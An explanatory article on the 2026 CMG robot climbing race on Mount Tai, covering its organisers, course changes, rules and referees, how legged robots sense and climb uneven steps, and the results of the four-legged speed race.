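# The 2026 Robot Race up Mount Tai

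## The event, the course and the rules

The CMG World Robot Mount Tai Climbing Competition was a set of races for robots on the stone stairway of Mount Tai, in the city of Tai'an in eastern China's Shandong province. CMG is China Media Group, the state broadcaster, which includes the television network CCTV. The first edition took place on 2 November 2026. Nearly 90 teams took part, using four-legged robots ("robot dogs"), humanoids, which have two legs, a torso and usually arms, or exoskeletons, powered frames that help the wearer's legs move. English-language reports vary the event's name, using "Challenge" for "Competition" or "Mount Taishan" for "Mount Tai".

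Mount Tai is the highest mountain in Shandong and a UNESCO World Heritage site. Chinese emperors made pilgrimages there for hundreds of years, according to the news agency AFP in CBS News' *Robots strut their stuff, race up sacred China mountain* (2026). The organisers chose the mountain for its difficult terrain. Global Times' *Inaugural CMG World Robot Mount Tai Competition enters qualifying phase* (2026) quotes them calling it a "natural extreme testing ground" and reports their hope that the race would bring robots closer to practical use.

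### Organisers and entrants

The launch notice from 央视新闻 (CCTV News), *首届“CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛”启动* (2026), lists the organisers as the Tai'an city government and three units of the broadcaster CMG: its new-media news centre, its Shandong bureau, and its centre for sports and youth programmes. CCTV News is part of CMG, so the broadcaster staged, filmed and reported on the race. AFP also worked from CCTV footage, and Global Times credited CCTV News for the winning time in the four-legged race.

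At the launch on 28 July, Tai'an's Communist Party secretary, Yang Hongtao, called CMG's robot contests a testing ground for technology and a propeller for industry. The city held a trade exhibition and investment meetings alongside the race, and afterwards announced 28 signed projects with a total investment of 3.95 billion yuan.

The city also gave the final count of entrants at a press conference on 10 November. *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛成果发布 部分场地将免费开放* (2026), from the Shandong news service 闪电新闻, reports 89 teams from 12 Chinese provinces and municipalities, and an overall finishing rate of 86.5%. The report mentions no teams from abroad in this count, although the event's name includes "World". The rate would match 77 of the 89 teams finishing, but the report does not define finishing, and the finish line for humanoids was less than halfway along the full course.

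Companies, universities and research institutes entered the race, according to *Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities* (Zhang, 2026). Beijing Lingyi Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of the robot maker Unitree, brought four robot dogs. Yobotics, a Shandong company, brought two four-legged models and a humanoid. Students from a Shandong University laboratory ran their own robot. An institute from Shenzhen entered all the legged events, and its engineer Wang Jian said it had practised more or less in secret on the hills near home. Some teams raced with another company's robot. The Yongda Zhicheng team, for example, entered a Unitree G1 humanoid.

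### The course

The course followed the ordinary visitors' path from Hongmen, the "Red Gate" at the foot of the mountain, to Zhongtianmen, the "Midway Gate to Heaven". A CCTV News (央视新闻) preview published the day before the race, *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛明日开赛* (2026), gives a length of 3.9 km, about 3,100 steps and a height difference of 600 m. That is an average gradient of roughly 15%, though the path climbs very unevenly. Its steepest section, the Twelve Bends, rises 92 m.

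The distances and step counts for the separate events show that the steps become more frequent higher up the course. The first 1.6 km, from Hongmen to a temple called Doumu Palace, has a little over 600 steps. The next 1.7 km, to Hutian Pavilion, has about 1,500. The last 600 m, to Zhongtianmen, has about 1,000, nearly a third of the total in less than a sixth of the distance. A robot that stops at Doumu Palace has covered about 40% of the path but climbed only a fifth of the steps.

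The steps vary in height and width, with stretches of flat stone and cobbles in between, chief referee Su Qingwei said in 华龙网's *赛前打磨调试 赛中及时优化 看机器人泰山“闯关”记* (2026), a CCTV News report that a Chongqing news site republished. Li Zhongzheng, one of the Shandong University students, told the same reporters about a very steep place near the start that narrowed to 18 or 19 cm. The laboratory's robot took two attempts to climb it but did not fall.

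Published times for people walking from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen vary widely, so any comparison with the robots depends on which figure is used. The July launch notice gave two to three hours, Zhang put the usual time at one and a half to two hours, and the November preview gave nearly one hour for a keen hill-walker.

No event went to the summit of Mount Tai, although headlines about the race can suggest otherwise. Even the longest races ended at Zhongtianmen, the midway gate, almost 700 m below the top. Standard reference figures put Zhongtianmen at about 850 m above sea level and the summit, the Jade Emperor Peak, at a little over 1,530 m. The Global Times report on qualifying is unclear about the distinction. It gives two to three hours as the time hikers need "to get to the top", the same figure that the launch notice gave for the walk to Zhongtianmen. Chen Xiyun, who led the Lingyi team,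 said after its win in the four-legged speed race that the robots had only got as far as Zhongtianmen and that the team hoped to reach Nantianmen, the "South Gate to Heaven" near the summit, in future.

### The events

The programme had four official events and one display challenge. The table compares the final courses with the plan the organisers announced in September.

| Event | Start | Finish | Length | Steps | September plan |
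|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid speed race | Hongmen | Doumu Palace | 1.6 km | over 600 | 2.6 km, over 1,800 steps |
| Optional further stretch for humanoids | Doumu Palace | Hutian Pavilion | about 1.7 km | about 1,500 | 0.6 km, over 1,000 steps |
| Four-legged speed race | Hongmen | Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | over 3,100 | 3.2 km, over 2,800 steps |
| Four-legged load-carrying race | Hongmen | Hutian Pavilion | 3.3 km | over 2,100 | 2.6 km, over 1,800 steps |
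| Exoskeleton event | Hongmen | Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | over 3,100 | 3.8 km, over 3,100 steps |
| All-terrain challenge (display) | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 3.2 km, over 2,800 steps |

The final figures come from the November preview, except those for the optional humanoid stretch, which were calculated by subtraction. The preview describes the all-terrain challenge as open to wheeled, tracked, spherical and other unusual machines, but does not specify a course. The organisers called the four-legged class "legged robots".

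Doumu Palace was a finish line, but teams whose humanoids reached it could continue towards Hutian Pavilion. 王 and 程 (2026), reporting from the scene in *科技攀登 “挑山工”托底 泰山挑山工将人形机器人接棒送下山*, wrote that if a team stopped at Doumu Palace, the mountain's porters, who normally haul supplies up the steps, carried its robot down.

Some reports give incomplete lists of the events. The Global Times article on qualifying leaves out the exoskeletons, and the newspaper's race-day list of official events leaves out the four-legged speed race, although the same article reports its winner. The race-day report from the state news agency Xinhua, *古老石阶邂逅前沿科技 首届世界机器人登泰山大赛举行* (滕 and 张, 2026), lists all five events and agrees with the preview.

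### How the plan changed

CMG launched the competition in July without announcing a race date, and described the path from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen as about 4.5 km long. On 10 September the organisers held a press conference in Tai'an and set the race for 29 October. CCTV News's report from that day, *机器人即将挑战登泰山，就在下个月！* (央视新闻, 2026), gives the length as 3.8 km. By the time qualifying began on 26 October, the race date had changed to 2 November, and the preview on 1 November gave the length as 3.9 km. Both ends of the path and the count of about 3,100 steps stayed the same, so the three lengths appear to be different measurements of one route.

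Under the September plan, most of the individual events started at Wanxian Tower, a landmark a short way above Hongmen. The final plan had the four official events start in the square at Hongmen. The two races for four-legged robots became longer only because of this lower start. Each kept its old finish and gained 0.7 km and about 300 steps at the bottom, where the path is gentle.

The humanoid course became a kilometre shorter and lost two-thirds of its steps. Its start moved down the hill like the others, and its finish moved down from Hutian Pavilion to Doumu Palace. The climb from Doumu Palace to Hutian Pavilion, compulsory in the September plan, became optional. The 1,000 steps up to Zhongtianmen, previously the optional stretch, were no longer part of the humanoid programme.

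The reports that give the new date and distances do not explain why the organisers changed them. It seems likely that the organisers made the humanoid course easier after watching the machines in testing, since it is hard to see why else they would have removed the steep part. Starting every race from the same square would have lengthened the four-legged races regardless of how the robot dogs performed in testing.

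It is also unclear when the courses changed. 快科技's *甩出人类几条街！机器狗登泰山竞速赛排位赛开赛* (2026), a technology site's report on the first day of qualifying, still gives the September distances for the humanoid and four-legged races. That could mean that the courses changed in the final week, or that the site copied an old announcement.

The November preview also leaves out the five "task points" that the September plan put along the load-carrying course.

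Under the September plan, teams would be able to book test runs on the real course, in batches, from the middle of that month, with a week of concentrated testing and qualifying just before the race. A local company, Shandong CCRC Technology Group, had also built a practice ground with 11 test tracks at the foot of the mountain. According to Global Times, it had S-shaped steps, narrow and slippery steps, steps that are hard for robots to detect, and a hanging safety system. The race therefore tested how well a robot could climb a difficult route that its team already knew, which is easier than climbing an unfamiliar one.

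### Referees who could not keep up

The original plan gave every robot its own referee to follow it from start to finish, but many referees fell behind in the preliminary runs. According to Su Qingwei in *機械人登泰山大賽臨時改設固定檢查點 裁判體能不支促賽制調整* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), referees get tired, while a robot can take a fresh battery and speed off again. The organisers switched to fixed checkpoints, with a referee every 50 to 60 m and extra people at blind bends and on the higher sections. Each referee recorded the robots that passed and followed each one for a short distance. At that spacing, the full course needs between 65 and 78 referees, not counting the extra people.

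This story became a small piece of evidence for how fast robots are improving. China Daily's *Robots' mountain climbing shows industry advances* (2026), which prints excerpts from a CCTV interview with two experts, attributes to them the statement that the rules for the finals were revised because referees could not keep pace in testing. In the version published by CCTV News (央视新闻), *新闻1+1丨机器人“登泰山”，产业如何再登高？* (2026), the interviewer mentions the change of format in a question, and Zhang Guoteng, a robotics professor at Shandong University, agrees that it reflected technical progress. Zhang was hardly a neutral observer, since he had just taken a team up the mountain and collected data there.

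The anecdote is probably true, since the chief referee tells it too, but it reflects human stamina as much as robot speed. The winning robot dog averaged about 5.4 km/h, a brisk walk on level ground. Keeping up that pace through 600 m of ascent is hard for most people, and harder for an official who may have to repeat the climb with the next robot. Su's account also covers only how officials watched the race, and does not connect the referees' trouble with the new distances.

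### What is known of the rules

The four-legged speed race was a time trial. Jimu News reporters watched the robots set off two minutes apart and saw some later starters overtake earlier ones (极目新闻, *世界机器人登泰山大赛*, 2026).

Sing Tao Daily reports two more rules. Teams could not give their robots any manual help during the race. If a robot ran off the course or endangered visitors while nobody was controlling it, the organisers would add penalty time according to the seriousness of the incident. The second rule implies that somebody would normally be controlling the robot.

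The first is hard to reconcile with what people saw on the mountain. 凤凰网's *机器人登泰山很能打，也很费“后勤”* (2026), a photo report on the Phoenix news site, shows team members replacing worn foot parts beside the steps. Its text mentions that some robots had to be pulled up some steep stretches by rope and others needed spray cooling. A second Phoenix report, *宇树机器人因过热退出登泰山大赛，被担架抬下山* (2026), describes a robot that finished with its operator leading it by a rope round the neck. AFP saw engineers rush in to repair a humanoid that had collapsed on the cobbles.

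Perhaps "manual help" meant only lifting or pushing, or perhaps repairs were allowed but took time. The referees may also not have enforced the rule strictly. The ropes matter most, because a rope that pulls a robot does part of the climbing for it. Some humanoids wore a safety rope against falls, which need not help them climb. If a robot pulled by a rope could count as a finisher, the 86.5% finishing rate is much weaker evidence of climbing ability than it seems.

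No full rulebook appears to be public, and the time limits, the scale of penalties and the rules on repairs are unknown. Su's remark about fresh batteries implies that teams could change them on the way, but it is unknown whether the clock kept running while they did. The published times therefore cannot show how long a robot spent climbing and how long it stood still while people worked on it. Xinhua's report names the winners and one special award, for the humanoid team that went fastest over the optional stretch, but gives no prize money.

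## How a robot climbs uneven stone steps

The course rises 600 m over about 3,100 steps. The steps average less than about 19 cm high, because the sloping stretches between flights also gain height. Many ordinary staircases have steps nearly that high, but Mount Tai's are irregular. Some are barely deep enough for half an adult foot, according to People's Daily Online's *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots* (2026). That would be about 13 cm from front to back. Rain also makes the steps slippery.

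Zhou Tong, deputy general manager of Yobotics, said in Xinhua's *跑赢人类后，机器人为啥还要去泰山“修炼”* (2026) that at every step the robot has to work out how high the stone is, whether the landing surface is wide enough, and how to shift its body to avoid falling.

### What the teams disclosed

The teams said little about how their robots climb uneven steps. An engineer from the company UNIUBI told Zhang that its robot dog used lidar, a laser distance sensor, to build a three-dimensional map of the terrain for navigation. The dog that won the speed race combined lidar with a depth camera, according to 快科技's *43分41秒登顶！首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛足式竞速冠军出炉* (2026). A general account from CCTV News (央视新闻) the day before the race described laser mapping, cameras on the chests of humanoids, and robots that sense force through their joints when a foot lands.

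None of these accounts covers how a team trained its software or how its robot chose where to step, so the best guide is published research on similar robots. The robot in two of the recent papers is the Unitree G1, the humanoid that the Yongda Zhicheng team entered, but that team may have run quite different software.

### Measuring the steps

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times its return. The distance is

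distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

where the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light from a step 1 m away returns after 6.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of 0.07 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1 cm. The sensor repeats the measurement many thousands of times a second in different directions. The resulting set of 3D points is a point cloud. A depth camera produces similar information as an image in which each pixel holds a distance.

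A robot can use the points to build two kinds of map. A large map of the mountain path helps it follow the route, which seems to be what UNIUBI's engineer described. To place a foot, it needs a small, detailed map of the ground within about a metre, refreshed many times a second.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs*, built such a map for the G1. It covers 1.4 m by 1.0 m around the robot in cells 5 cm wide, each storing one height. New lidar measurements arrive 10 times a second. The software redraws the map 50 times a second, using its estimate of how far the robot has moved between measurements.

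Stairs are difficult for this method because few pulses come back from the vertical face of a step (the riser), and the ground directly under the robot is out of the lidar's view. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept old points in the blind area until the robot had moved on, and trained a neural network to fill gaps without blurring the step edges. In simulation, the average height error near edges was about 0.8 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an earlier network. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports errors of about 1 cm on two real staircases of standard construction. Errors are likely to be larger on worn stone.

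A map with 5 cm cells also poorly locates the edges of narrow steps, where the foot has the least room. A 13 cm tread (the part of a step that the foot lands on) spans fewer than three cells.

Some controllers don't use a map. *PointWalker* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) fed 350 raw lidar points directly into the controller of a four-legged Deep Robotics X30. The robot succeeded on 93.2% of simulated staircases, compared with 86.7% for a version that used a height map and 94.6% for one that used depth images. The simulated stairs had see-through steel treads, which a map with one height per cell represents badly. The height map's disadvantage would probably be smaller on solid stone.

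### Why cameras moved to the chest

CCTV News reported that many humanoids at the race carried their cameras on the chest. A camera in the head sees further, but the area around the feet can be in its blind spot. Humanoids also have more trouble than robot dogs controlling their centre of gravity, so a badly placed foot is a more serious problem for them.

A lower camera sees ground closer to the robot's feet. If the lower edge of its view points 60° below horizontal, the nearest visible point on level ground is about 69 cm ahead from a head 1.2 m high, and about 52 cm ahead from a chest 0.9 m high. The error of a stereo depth camera, which compares two views, grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the lower position also cuts the error on the ground directly below by almost half. Tilting the camera further down helps more. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mounts its camera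 on the base of a Noetix E1 humanoid, pitched at 60°.

A head camera can still work if the controller also receives earlier images. *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used one on a G1. In simulation, removing the image history reduced success at crossing a small box from 99% to under 2%, but hardly changed success on stairs. This is probably because the box leaves the camera's view before the foot reaches it, whereas the next stair looks like the ones still in view. On Mount Tai the next stair may look quite different, which is a good reason to use a camera that keeps it in view.

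A chest camera cannot see behind the robot, and the robot's own legs can hide the ground from it, so CCTV overstated the camera's view when it said there was no blind spot.

### Choosing a foothold

A robot can choose its foothold by an explicit search. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FastStair*, describe one for the LimX Oli, a humanoid 1.65 m tall. The search starts from the place where the foot would land on flat ground at the commanded speed. It then examines the map cells in a square of 60 cm around that place and gives each a cost with three parts:

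- the distance from the normal step length and width
- the effect on the robot's balance
- the steepness of the ground, averaged over an area the size of the foot

The robot chooses the cell with the best score as its target. Cells on a step edge score badly because the height changes sharply there, so the targets tend to fall near the middle of the treads.

Liu and colleagues ran this search only during training. The robot earned a reward for putting its foot near the target, and the finished controller places its feet without calculating a target. Li and colleagues' controller also has no separate stage for choosing footholds. In controllers like these, the foothold is wherever the foot lands after a series of joint commands.

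### From sensor readings to joint torques

The locomotion controller is the software that produces those commands. In all of these papers it is a neural network. The one in *PointWalker* runs 50 times a second and takes in:

- the lidar points
- the body's rotation speed and its tilt relative to gravity
- the angle and speed of each of the 12 leg joints
- the previous command to the joints
- the desired speed and direction
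- a clock signal that sets the rhythm of the steps

It receives the last five sets of body and joint readings, so it also has a short history of the motion. Its output is 12 numbers, which the software converts into a target angle for each joint. A simpler rule then turns each target into a torque, the turning force of the motor:

τ = kp(q* − q) − kd·q̇

Here τ is the torque, q* is the target angle, q is the measured angle and q̇ is how fast the joint is turning. The constant kp sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, like the stiffness of a spring. The constant kd sets how strongly it resists motion, like a damper.

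The X30's knees use a kp of 120 newton-metres per radian and a kd of 3 newton-metre-seconds per radian. If a knee is 0.2 radians (about 11°) short of its target and turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 120 × 0.2 − 3 × 1 = 21 newton-metres, which is below the motor's limit of 150 newton-metres.

Under this rule, a joint that has reached its target and stopped produces no torque. To push the body up a step, the controller therefore has to set a target beyond the angle the joint will reach. The rule also makes the leg slightly springy, which softens the landing when the stone is higher or lower than expected.

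A fast robot has little time for any of this. The winning robot dog averaged 1.5 m/s, so a controller running 50 times a second would issue a new command every 3 cm. Li and colleagues trained with lidar delays of 40 to 60 milliseconds. In that time, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 6 to 9 cm, about half the depth of the narrowest treads.

The controller decides how to move the legs but does not choose the route, so a robot that climbs well may still need a person to steer it. Zhu and colleagues had a person send speed commands by remote control, and Li and colleagues had an operator give a constant forward command. A caption in Phoenix's (凤凰网) race-day photo report describes technicians running along the path while steering four-legged robots. UNIUBI's Wang Yingtong told Xinhua that navigation and planning are the robot's "brain", while the joint motors and motion control are its "cerebellum".

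### Training on simulated stairs

Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At first the simulated robot moves almost at random and falls. It gains reward for matching the commanded speed and loses reward for tilting, slipping, hitting things or stepping on edges. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

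Li and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for about 50 hours on four graphics processors. The steps started at 10 cm and increased to 28 cm, and a robot moved to harder terrain once it had travelled far enough. The simulation also varied the friction, motor strength, load and delays, and added false lidar points. Such randomisation is meant to make the real robot resemble one more variation of the simulated ones. The researchers then put the network on the X30 without further training.

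Most training stairs are regular, with every step in a flight the same size. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) includes a "random stair", in which the height and depth of each step are multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%, so a 19 cm step would typically be off by about 4 cm. Of the training stairs in these papers, this is the closest match to Mount Tai's.

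The treads match less well. Miki, Jiang, Lyu and their respective colleagues all trained on treads with a nominal depth of at least 25 cm, and Li and colleagues used 28 cm throughout. Steps half as deep as a foot are far shallower than these. The teams at Mount Tai could have closed this gap by scanning the real steps during their test runs and training on copies, but no team is known to have said it did.

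### Why success in simulation can fail on stone

A controller trained by reinforcement learning will exploit errors in its simulation if doing so earns reward. Miki and colleagues first built their simulated stairs from a height map, which made the risers lean slightly. The controller learned to use the lean and then did poorly on real stairs, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes with vertical faces.

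Step edges cause a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues explain that a controller rewarded for saving energy tends to take short steps and land on the nearest edge. Simulated edges hold the foot reliably, but real ones may not. The researchers trained one controller with a penalty for stepping near edges and one without, then tested each 10 times on the real robot.

| | Simulation, with penalty | Simulation, without | Real robot, with penalty | Real robot, without |
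|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 99.82% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In simulation the two versions were practically equal. With only ten attempts, the difference going up could be chance, but the version with the penalty did better on stairs in both directions and on a gap. Mount Tai also has rounded edges, wet stone and grit, so the difference there may well be larger.

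### What a few centimetres change

Suppose a step is 19 cm high, but the robot's map shows it as 16 cm. If the controller lifts the toe 2 cm above the mapped height, the toe reaches 18 cm and hits the riser 1 cm below the top. The robot trips because its body keeps moving forward after the foot has stopped.

In the opposite error, the map shows a 19 cm step that is really 16 cm high, so the foot has to drop 3 cm further than expected before it touches stone. A humanoid whose feet are 20 cm apart would lean about 8.5° to that side if its legs did not adjust. The same drop would tilt a robot dog with 60 cm between its front and back feet by about 3°.

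A horizontal error is just as serious on a narrow tread. If a foot 20 cm long lands on a tread 13 cm deep, even perfect placement supports only 65% of the sole, and an error of 3 cm reduces that to 50%. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the version without the edge penalty had on average half of each foot supported going downstairs. The same version failed in four of ten real descents.

On the narrowest treads, a robot may have to land on the edge to avoid hitting the riser, so Jiang and colleagues gave the controller a separate penalty for each.

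### Feeling the ground

When a foot lands, the leg's joints no longer turn as expected. The controller detects the difference in its next readings and can then correct a wrong map. Miki and colleagues tested this with a block of soft foam, which their four-legged robot's sensors registered as solid, and a transparent block, which the sensors missed. In both cases the controller revised its estimate of the ground height after contact and changed the robot's gait.

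In another test, the robot tried to climb two steps with its sensors completely covered. It bumped into the first riser, adjusted its gait and climbed both steps.

Touch is limited because the robot has to hit something first. In another test, Miki and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier one that relied on touch alone, using single wooden steps from 12 to 36.5 cm high. The earlier controller's success rate dropped at 20 cm, where the front legs began to get stuck, while the newer controller was reliable up to 30.5 cm. Mount Tai's steps average at most 19 cm, just below the height at which touch alone began to fail on that robot, but the taller steps exceed that height.

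Lyu and colleagues ran a related test on a simulated humanoid by freezing its camera on the last image. The robot still climbed the stairs every time and succeeded on 84.5% of descents, but it failed every attempt at stepping stones and gaps. A frozen image still describes a regular staircase fairly well. It would probably describe Mount Tai's steps less well than regular stairs but better than stepping stones.

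### Balance on four legs and on two

A robot standing still stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet on the ground. For illustration, a robot dog whose feet are 60 cm apart lengthwise and 40 cm apart across encloses 0.24 m². If it lifts one foot, the other three form a triangle of 0.12 m². A humanoid on one leg has only the sole of that foot, perhaps 20 cm by 8 cm, or 0.016 m², which is less than a seventh of the dog's triangle. A step too narrow for the whole sole reduces this area further.

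The humanoid's height also makes it less stable than the dog. Its centre of mass is 70 cm up, with only 4 cm of sole on either side, so it tips sideways once it leans more than about 3°. The dog's centre of mass is 45 cm up, with 20 cm of support on either side, so it can lean about 24° with all four feet down.

At speed, the comparison changes. A trotting dog has only two diagonal feet on the ground at a time, and the enclosed area shrinks almost to a line. Both kinds of robot then stay up by putting the next foot in the right place. Liu and colleagues calculate that place by treating the humanoid as an upside-down pendulum:

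ξ = x + ẋ/ω, with ω = √(g/z)

Here x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ẋ is its speed, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot places its foot at ξ, its body comes to rest above that foot, so it steps slightly short of ξ to keep walking.

When the centre of mass is 1 m high, ξ is 16 cm ahead of it at 0.5 m/s and 53 cm ahead at 1.65 m/s. On a flat floor the foot can go wherever balance requires, but on a staircase that place may be an edge or a riser. The robot must then change its speed, step length or timing. At high speed, Liu and colleagues' humanoid took two stairs in one stride, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

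A robot dog faces the same conflict, but its feet are further apart, and it has two more of them than a humanoid to help it recover from a misstep. This fits People's Daily Online's report that some robot dogs at the race stumbled or bumped into walls, while several humanoids lost their balance and some fell soon after setting off.

### From a Swiss hike to recent stair tests

Legged robots had climbed mountain paths before. Miki and colleagues sent ANYmal, a four-legged robot, around a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel in Switzerland, with 120 m of ascent and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the 35 listed for walkers on the official sign. The whole loop took 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner had estimated. The robot did not fall, and people intervened only to refit a detached shoe and change batteries.

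The robot's controller took in 208 height readings, 52 around each foot, from a map refreshed 20 times a second. A "teacher" network first learned to walk in simulation with perfect information about the ground. A "student" network then learned to copy it using only the noisy readings that a real robot would have. In 10% of the student's training runs, noise made the height readings useless, so the student learned how far to rely on the map and when to fall back on touch.

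In *PointWalker*, a recent successor, the X30 carried 25 kg along a 2.5 km mountain route with 200 m of ascent in about 46 minutes. It gained about 4.3 m of height a minute, close to ANYmal's 3.9 m on the way up. The winner at Mount Tai gained almost 14 m a minute. The robots and paths were different, and neither research team was racing, so the gap does not measure progress in the software alone.

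The recent papers also report tests on real stairs.

| Paper | Robot | Sensor | Stairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | X30, four legs | four lidars | steel grating, 25 cm steps, 45° | climbed, also with a 50 kg load |
| Lyu and colleagues | Noetix E1, humanoid | depth camera | indoor, 20 cm steps | 20 of 20 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Noetix E1, humanoid | depth camera, facing away | 15 cm steps, up and down backwards | 20 of 20 |
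| Jiang and colleagues | Unitree G1, humanoid | lidar | 15 cm steps, 20 cm treads | climbed forwards, backwards and sideways |
| Liu and colleagues | LimX Oli, humanoid | depth camera | 33 steps of 17 cm | climbed in 12 seconds |

Liu and colleagues got their result on a spiral staircase at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou, where their method won a stair-running contest. Jiang and colleagues also walked their G1 outdoors for more than 400 m over slopes and stairs before choosing to stop. Several of the researchers work for the companies that make the robots, including LimX, Noetix and Deep Robotics.

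These results make it plausible that a humanoid could climb the lower part of Mount Tai, but they come from far fewer steps. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% per staircase. A robot would have to fall no more than about once in 5,700 steps to have a 90% chance of finishing the 600-step humanoid course without a fall, and no more than about once in 29,000 steps to have the same chance on the full 3,100.

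## The four-legged speed race

Beijing Lingyi Technology won the four-legged speed race in an official time of 43 minutes 41 seconds over the full 3.9 km from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen. The climb took 41 minutes 41 seconds, and the referees added a two-minute penalty. The winning robot was a Unitree A2, according to *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛收官，宇树科技斩获1金2银* (杨, 2026). Shanghai Gaoyi Technology came second, also with an A2.

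Xinhua's feature on the race describes the team's leader, Chen Xiyun, as a marketing manager at Unitree, Lingyi's parent company, so the team was in effect the manufacturer's own entry.

Press reports of the race do not give the runner-up's time, so it is unclear how close the race was or whether penalties decided it. They also do not name the third-placed team or give the number of starters and finishers. The city's finishing rate of 86.5% covers all the events together.

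### The winning robot

The winner raced as number B01. 快科技 credits its win to its lidar and depth camera, a low centre of gravity, the stability of four feet and a gait it can adjust within milliseconds. These features are normal for a modern robot dog, so they do not explain why this one beat the others.

Two different teams took first and second place with the A2, which suggests that the machine itself mattered. This is weak evidence, though, since A2s may have made up a large part of the field.

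Some robot dogs have a powered wheel at the end of each leg, which would help on the gentle first 1.6 km of the course. The winner probably had ordinary feet, because the reports call it an A2 and Unitree marks its wheeled models with a W, as in B2-W.

It is less clear whether the rules allowed wheeled legs. The September plan from 央视新闻 put wheeled machines in the display challenge but did not mention wheeled legs. The captions in Sina's photo series *山东泰安：首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛排位赛* (2026) describe both legged and wheel-legged robots setting off from Hongmen in qualifying on 26 October, but do not name the event each robot had entered.

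### Penalties and autonomy

*机器人登泰山* (东木褚, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, gives the most detailed account of the scoring. A robot could have 50 or 100 seconds added to its time if people helped it by hand or carried it, or if it ran off the course. The result also depended on how autonomous the robot was, so the first robot across the line did not necessarily win.

Sing Tao Daily had reported that teams could not give manual help at all. If both accounts are right, a team that broke the ban lost time but stayed in the race.

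The winner's 120-second penalty does not fit this scale, because no combination of 50s and 100s adds up to 120. There may have been other penalties, or one of the figures may be wrong. The reason for the penalty is also unknown. 杨 wrote that the A2 ran in fully autonomous mode throughout, as did 胡 (2026) in *宇树机器狗“登泰山”斩获1金2银，官方未派出人形机器人参赛*. A penalty for human help would cast doubt on that claim, but one for running off the course would not.

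The claim probably comes from Unitree. The articles by 杨 and 胡 share whole phrases and appeared within 15 minutes of each other on the evening of the race. 每日经济新闻's *宇树A2机器狗登泰山夺冠，43分41秒完成3100余级台阶挑战* (2026) appeared in the same 15 minutes and cites information from Unitree for the second places. Photographs can confirm a robot's model, but not whether somebody was steering it.

The organisers' weighting for autonomy is also unknown. For the winner, 41:41 plus 2:00 is exactly 43:41, so the weighting apparently left its time unchanged. If the organisers added time for remotely controlled robots, one of them could have climbed faster than the A2 and still lost.

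### The run

The robots started two minutes apart, so one that caught the robot in front halfway up was on course for a time four minutes shorter, a difference of about a tenth of the winner's time. The overtaking that Jimu News reporters saw therefore suggests large differences in speed or long stops by the slower robots.

The same reporters saw operators jogging to keep up. One robot dog got so far ahead of its operator that it had to stop and wait, according to Xinhua's *Robot dog waits for human teammate at climbing contest* (2026). Videos of exhausted engineers chasing robot dogs became the most popular images of the event.

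If a person has to steer the robot from close by, it can't climb faster than that person for long. A fully autonomous robot doesn't have this limit, although its team may still want somebody near enough to deal with a fault.

Xinhua's reporters also saw robots stumble and bump into the rock wall beside the path. They did not say what kind of robots these were, but People's Daily Online reported the same problems with robot dogs. The two problems probably have different causes. A stumble usually means a foot landed badly, while a robot that hits a wall has taken the wrong line or turned too late, which may be due to its navigation software or the person steering it. Neither outlet gave the number of accidents or the time lost to them.

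### How fast the winner climbed

The official time of 43 minutes 41 seconds is 2,621 seconds, or 0.728 hours. Over the published course it gives these averages:

- 3.9 km ÷ 0.728 h ≈ 5.4 km/h
- 600 m ÷ 0.728 h ≈ 820 m of ascent an hour
- 3,100 steps ÷ 2,621 s ≈ 1.2 stone steps a second

Without the penalty, the time is 2,501 seconds and the averages rise to 5.6 km/h, about 860 m of ascent an hour and 1.24 steps a second. These figures describe the robot's climb better, but most reports give the official time.

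The averages don't show how the speed changed along the course, and no split times are public. Zhou Tong of Yobotics told Xinhua that 3 m/s might be considered sufficient in a laboratory. If the robot covered the first 1.6 km at that speed, it would have taken about 9 minutes. That would leave nearly 33 minutes for the remaining 2.3 km and 2,500 steps, an average of about 1.2 m/s.

Zhou also said teams preparing for competitions try to reach 6 or even 7 m/s. The winner averaged about a quarter of 6 m/s, so a robot dog's top speed on good ground is a poor predictor of its time on Mount Tai.

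### The qualifying run and the faster test

On 26 October, a week before the race, a robot dog from GENISOM AI (智身科技) won qualifying with a time of about one hour, according to 快科技. The steps were wet from rain, and the organisers also used the day to test their support arrangements.

The length of the run is slightly uncertain, because 快科技's report still includes the old 3.2 km course, but according to Sina's captions the robots started from Hongmen. If this robot climbed the full 600 m, it ascended at just under three-quarters of the winner's rate. The two robots came from different companies, so the gap does not show how much any robot improved in a week.

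The fastest climb any team reported took place during a test. UNIUBI AI, a Hangzhou company, told Zhang that its robot dog Cyvet had gone from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen autonomously in 35 minutes 47 seconds. That is almost eight minutes less than the winner's official time and almost six minutes less than the winner's time without the penalty.

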